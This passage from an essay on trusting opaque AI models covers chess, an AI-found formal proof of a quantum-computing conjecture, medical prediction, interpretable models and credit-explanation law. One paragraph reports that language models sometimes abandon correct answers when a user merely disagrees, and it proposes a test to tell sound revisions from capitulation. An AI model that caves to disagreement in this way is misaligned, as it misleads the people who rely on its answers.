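The proxy itself is easy to understand, because a researcher can calculate its output from eleven measures of fragment length, a familiar concept. This doesn't guarantee the same understanding of Pleiades, the large model behind the discovery, which might respond differently to the same change in fragment length. Nobody knows why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments. The researcher's only evidence that length supports a diagnosis is that the two went together in small groups of people.

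The grandmaster's situation is almost the reverse. Nobody explained AlphaZero's network to the players, but a player who has understood the bishop puzzle knows that the queen sacrifice works because a pawn has moved forward. This player understands how the right move depends on the position and why the position supports it. In chess, that is also most of what there is to understand about the phenomenon, since a move's strength depends only on what can follow it.

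Matching AlphaZero's move isn't enough to show this understanding. A better test would apply Hills's requirement about slightly different cases. Researchers could put the pawn back on its original square, where the sacrifice would lose, and see whether the grandmaster still played it.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

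The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are each +1 or −1 and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably over random inputs, at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading a few entries of its data is a polynomial of this kind. If the conjecture is true, a classical computer can keep reading the most influential remaining entry until the answer hardly varies. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on most random inputs.

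The simplest case shows what it is like to see why such a statement is true. A polynomial of degree one is a constant plus a sum of terms $a_i x_i$. Because its value can't leave the range from 0 to 1, the sizes of the $a_i$ can add up to at most ½. Its variance is then

$$\sum_i a_i^2\;\le\;\max_i|a_i|\sum_i|a_i|\;\le\;\tfrac12\max_i|a_i|$$

If the variance is 0.1, some $a_i$ must have a size of at least 0.2, and flipping that variable changes the value by at least 0.4. Tiny effects can produce a lot of variation only if there are so many of them that they would push the value out of range if they all pointed the same way.

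Someone who understands this can also work out that the conclusion fails if the range is unlimited. The sum of 10,000 variables divided by 100 has a variance of 1, but flipping any one of them changes the result by only 0.02.

A person with only Lean's certificate for the full theorem couldn't do this. If they deleted the assumption about the range, Lean would reject the proof, but that wouldn't show that the theorem had become false. Boghossian notes that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but that nobody could reasonably infer it from them in a single step. A formal proof gets from the axioms to the theorem in steps small enough to check, and a reader can confirm that each one follows without seeing why the theorem is true. The proof is a complete argument in Boghossian's sense, whether or not anything inferred the conclusion.

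Experts are no longer in that position. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who made the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. They can understand the mathematics without knowing anything about how the AI system found the proof.

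## Relying on a pattern that nobody can explain

A doctor who can't wait for an explanation of a model's estimate may still know how often such estimates have been right. Doctors have long relied on evidence that a treatment works without knowing why it does. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

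Trusting a plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who took neither.

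These cases support judging a treatment by its results. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, but a test of a classifier usually measures only whether its predictions match the outcomes. Acting on an accurate prediction can still do harm, as the asthma pattern showed. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would compare the health of patients whose doctors used the model with that of patients whose doctors didn't.

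### What a track record supports

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque medical models with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, which is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

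- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it.
- **Past use.** Earlier systems built in similar ways have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results are sound.

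Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains an opaque model by drawing heat maps, users need a reason to trust that program, and if it is opaque too, they face the same problem again. This is a good argument against heat maps that nobody has validated. It is much weaker against an explanation short enough to check by hand, and it doesn't apply when the model itself is readable. Durán and Jongsma do accept transparency as a further sign of reliability.

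Their formal definition is also easy to satisfy. It requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A model that is right 60% of the time could meet this condition, so a hospital can't use the definition to decide whether a model is reliable enough.

A good overall record may also hide a poor one for some patients. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are pregnant, and the model is right about all 20. A model that was wrong about 14% of pregnant patients would still have a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The hospital therefore has much weaker evidence about pregnant patients than about patients overall.

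Even a justified belief may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and disagree about which risk is worse. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including that a justified belief may not be enough to justify an action.

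### When conditions change

A track record comes from particular places and times. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A hospital can partly address this by testing a model on its own patients before relying on it, but conditions can change after the test.

Take the patient whose eighty weak cues gave an 85% chance of ketoacidosis. Suppose a software update makes 35 of those cues appear in every patient's record. They no longer carry any information, but the model still counts them and puts the chance at 85%. Only the other 45 cues are still evidence, so the true chance is 50%.

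The hospital could discover this by following up the patients the model flags. Among 20 patients with this estimate, it would expect 17 to have ketoacidosis and would find about 10. But it would get that evidence only after the model had started to fail. Somebody who knew which cues the model used could have predicted the problem when the hospital announced the update, which even an excellent track record would not have made possible.

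In some fields the evidence arrives late or never. A blood test can confirm ketoacidosis the same day, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The lender rarely learns that a refusal was a mistake, because it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, not with opaque models and separate explanations. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate.

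COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Doctors could face a similar problem. If a patient says they ran out of insulin a week ago, this should raise the estimated risk, but the model may already have counted part of that evidence through the late refill. A doctor who doesn't know what the model counted can't tell how much to raise the estimate.

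A complicated model also gives people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If people enter each piece wrongly 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants' forms will contain at least one error.

Some of this is an argument against secrecy rather than opacity. Judges could see from a published list of inputs that the seriousness of the crime was missing, even if nobody could follow the formula. But Rudin is right that when a readable model performs equally well, there is little reason to accept the extra risks of an opaque one. She had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a completely opaque model. The choice is harder when the opaque model performs better, which may be more common with images.

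Several authors have suggested that putting readability before accuracy in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice", according to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022). Their paper, *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defends readable models against this charge. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cancers and a readable one detects 85. If doctors understand the readable model well enough to catch eight of the 15 cancers it misses, but catch only one of the ten that the opaque model misses, then 93 cancers are detected with the readable model and 91 with the opaque one. The numbers are invented, but they show why hospitals should measure the accuracy of doctors and models together.

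Rudin also objects to adding explanations to an opaque model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users may not know when. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Researchers can test the effect on accuracy by comparing doctors with and without the explanations. The benefit for justification is more doubtful, because an unfaithful explanation can also make a bad decision easier to defend.

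### Whether people are owed reasons

People may be entitled to more than accuracy. Selbst and Barocas discuss three purposes of explaining a decision: respecting the person affected, helping them get a better result next time, and exposing the basis of the decision to criticism. They cite Tom Tyler's finding that people may accept a procedure as fair even when they lose, if they are treated with respect. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have value in themselves but deny that this value automatically outweighs accuracy or fairness.

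Being able to criticize a decision probably matters most. A borrower who learns that a missed payment counted against them can show that the bank recorded it wrongly, but a score alone gives them nothing specific to dispute. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, similarly want explanations that people can use to contest a decision. They argue that a good answer to a "why" question compares what happened with an alternative, selects a few causes and allows for discussion.

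How strong this claim is depends on who a mistake would harm. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and a false alarm may lead only to an extra blood test. But a lender can profit from a model that is accurate on average even if its mistakes cause some reliable borrowers to lose a home. Those borrowers can reasonably ask for more than evidence that the model works well for the lender.

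### The charge of a double standard

People also decide on hunches they can't state. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. When a judge explains a sentence, nobody expects an account of what happened in the judge's brain. The judge offers a few beliefs and aims, and may have chosen the outcome before looking for precedents. The paper also cites a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

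Zerilli, Knott and colleagues criticise a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use AI in decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation". The committee thought this might mean delaying the use of deep networks for some purposes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object that this could keep better decision-making tools out of the fields that would gain most from them, while people continue to make the same decisions with less complete explanations.

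Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, proposes a standard that AI could meet. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation that resembles an account of someone's beliefs and goals and lets them track how the system behaves. This works when the beliefs make sense, but it works less well for the employees who installed their own web browser and stayed longer in their jobs. "The model expects these applicants to stay longer" lets people track the model's behaviour, but it doesn't help them judge whether an employer should hire on that basis.

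In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument that he states as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second premise is easy to doubt, because if people are equally opaque, we could demand more of both. For example, employers who distrust interviewers' hunches can already make them ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers. Scale also matters, since one flawed model used in twenty hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them, while twenty doctors have different hunches, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard and identifies two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms.

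### Follow-up questions and objections

The first premise is about how well people and machines can report what caused a decision. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support it by showing that people often cite the wrong causes. But people who demand reasons usually want to use them, and people and machines are less evenly matched at giving reasons that can be used.

A radiologist who judges at a glance that a shadow is a tumour can reconsider when a colleague asks whether it might be a fold in the patient's clothing, even if the radiologist never learns what caused the first impression. Giving a reason also commits the radiologist to it. If the radiologist cites the shadow's ragged edge, colleagues can ask why a similar edge didn't matter last week. An appeal court can question a judge's written reasons in much the same way.

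Researchers can answer some questions about a decision better when a classifier made it than when a person did, because they can change one input and rerun the classifier as often as they like. A radiologist can't forget having seen an image and judge it afresh. But a classifier can use only the information in its inputs. If a patient refilled a prescription late because a flood closed the pharmacy, a doctor who knows this can discount the delay, but a model whose only relevant input is the refill date can't.

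A language model can take the flood into account because users can give it any objection they can put into words. However, models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user merely disagrees, so a change of answer doesn't show that the model has responded to a reason. A fair test would include both sound and unsound objections. If a model changed its answer after 80% of the sound ones and 75% of the unsound ones, it would mostly be reacting to disagreement. If the figures were 80% and 10%, its revisions would be useful whatever was happening inside it. Researchers should give people the same test, since a stubborn or timid doctor might also do badly.

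The doctor and the model can also share the work, with the model making the estimate and the doctor handling objections. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. But if a scan looks strange, the doctor can ask a physicist, who may know that a metal implant has distorted it. When nobody can explain a pattern, the doctor has no such expert to ask. The doctor can still overrule the model, but may have little basis for deciding when.

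### Higher stakes require more knowledge

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that how much people need to know about a model depends on the harm a mistake could do. *Inductive risk* is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The worse the consequences of such an error, the more evidence people should require.

To rely on an opaque model, people need stronger evidence from outside the model that the relationship it found is real, and better evidence that the model uses the features they think it uses. Sullivan applies both requirements to the network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, so she requires much stronger evidence for this network than for one that detects skin cancer. The discovery that the network relied on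 grooming shows why people need to check which features a model uses.

Values can affect which data count as accurate. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops. The records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that drivers' own reports, or a third person's judgment from the licence photograph, might reduce errors. Choosing among these sources involves deciding what "race" means in the study and which errors matter most.

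Sullivan's argument concerns when a model can explain something, not when people may use it. She allows that some high-stakes uses might even require less transparency. But a simple calculation shows how stakes affect the decision to act. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient has ketoacidosis, $B$ the benefit of acting if they do, and $C$ the harm of acting if they don't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

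$$pB>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose the benefit of detecting a case is fifty times the harm of an unnecessary blood test. The hospital should then test anyone whose chance of having the condition is above about 2%. Suppose also that giving insulin without waiting for the test harms a patient who doesn't need it four times as much as it helps one who does. The hospital should then give insulin without waiting only if the chance is above 80%.

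An estimate of 85% justifies both the blood test and the insulin if it is correct. After the software update, the true chance is only 50%, which still justifies the test but not the insulin. The unexplained pattern is therefore reliable enough to prompt a test that can correct the estimate, but not to replace that test. When no such check exists and the action is hard to reverse, people need much better evidence that the estimate still holds, and knowing what the model relies on is one of the main sources of that evidence.

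### What the law requires

Laws that require explanations mostly deal with inscrutable rules, which are too hard to understand, and do much less about nonintuitive rules, which people can understand without seeing why they work. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant because of their web browser, the lender can easily name that factor, but nobody can say why it predicts repayment.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, so it can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. However, under the official commentary that Selbst and Barocas quote, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The commentary also requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its relationship to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant.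 In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, published guidance that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The duty would remain if the bureau withdrew that guidance, because it is in the statute.

Selbst and Barocas think such notices are a weak protection against discrimination. Each applicant learns only about their own case, so they can't see whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. A lender could also honestly cite a factor that happens to stand in for race.

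In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. Courts across the EU must follow this interpretation of the GDPR.

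Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. It covers significant decisions based on many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, anyone who wants to use it would need to check the timetable now in force.

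| Legal duty | What the applicant might learn |
|---|---|
| American credit notice | Their web browser was a principal reason for the refusal |
| GDPR | How the lender used their data, and perhaps that another browser would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What role the AI system played, and the main elements of the decision |

None of these duties clearly requires the lender to show why an applicant's choice of browser is related to repayment. The applicant could learn the whole rule, install another browser and be accepted next time without knowing whether the rule made sense.

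### Documenting how people built the model

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers record the aims and constraints they started with when building a model, how these shaped it, and how people use its output. None of this would be apparent from the model's weights. For example, a lender that wants to minimise defaults may train a different model from one that wants to maximise profit. One lender may automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while another may have staff review every case between 40% and 60%.

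Developers could publish the record as an impact statement, much as American agencies do for projects that affect the environment. Or they could keep it private until a regulator or court needs it. The GDPR already requires private assessments of this kind for high-risk uses of personal data.

To show how this would help, Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default, but nobody can explain why, and the model refuses Black applicants more often than others. An engineer asked in court to explain the connection can say only that it appears in the data. If the team had documented the model's development, the engineer might be able to show that they had tested the model without the social media data and found that the racial gap in refusals was larger. The lender would then have a relevant reason for using the data, even though the connection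 would still be unexplained.

The example assumes that courts allow claims over unequal effects without proof of intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to rule out such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the example may no longer fit American credit cases. Regulators and courts could still use the same kind of evidence wherever the law allows these claims.

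Records can justify choosing one model over another and show whether developers took reasonable care, but they can't show why a pattern exists or guarantee that it will continue. A company may write its records with a future lawsuit in mind, so a regulator should prefer dated test results to a general account of good intentions. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to justify even with full documentation.

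Sometimes the records show that the main problem is how the pattern is used. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an accurate prediction of default to find reliable borrowers in neglected communities and charge them more than their risk warrants. The lender's use of the prediction is wrong even if the prediction is sound and every feature in it is easy to understand.
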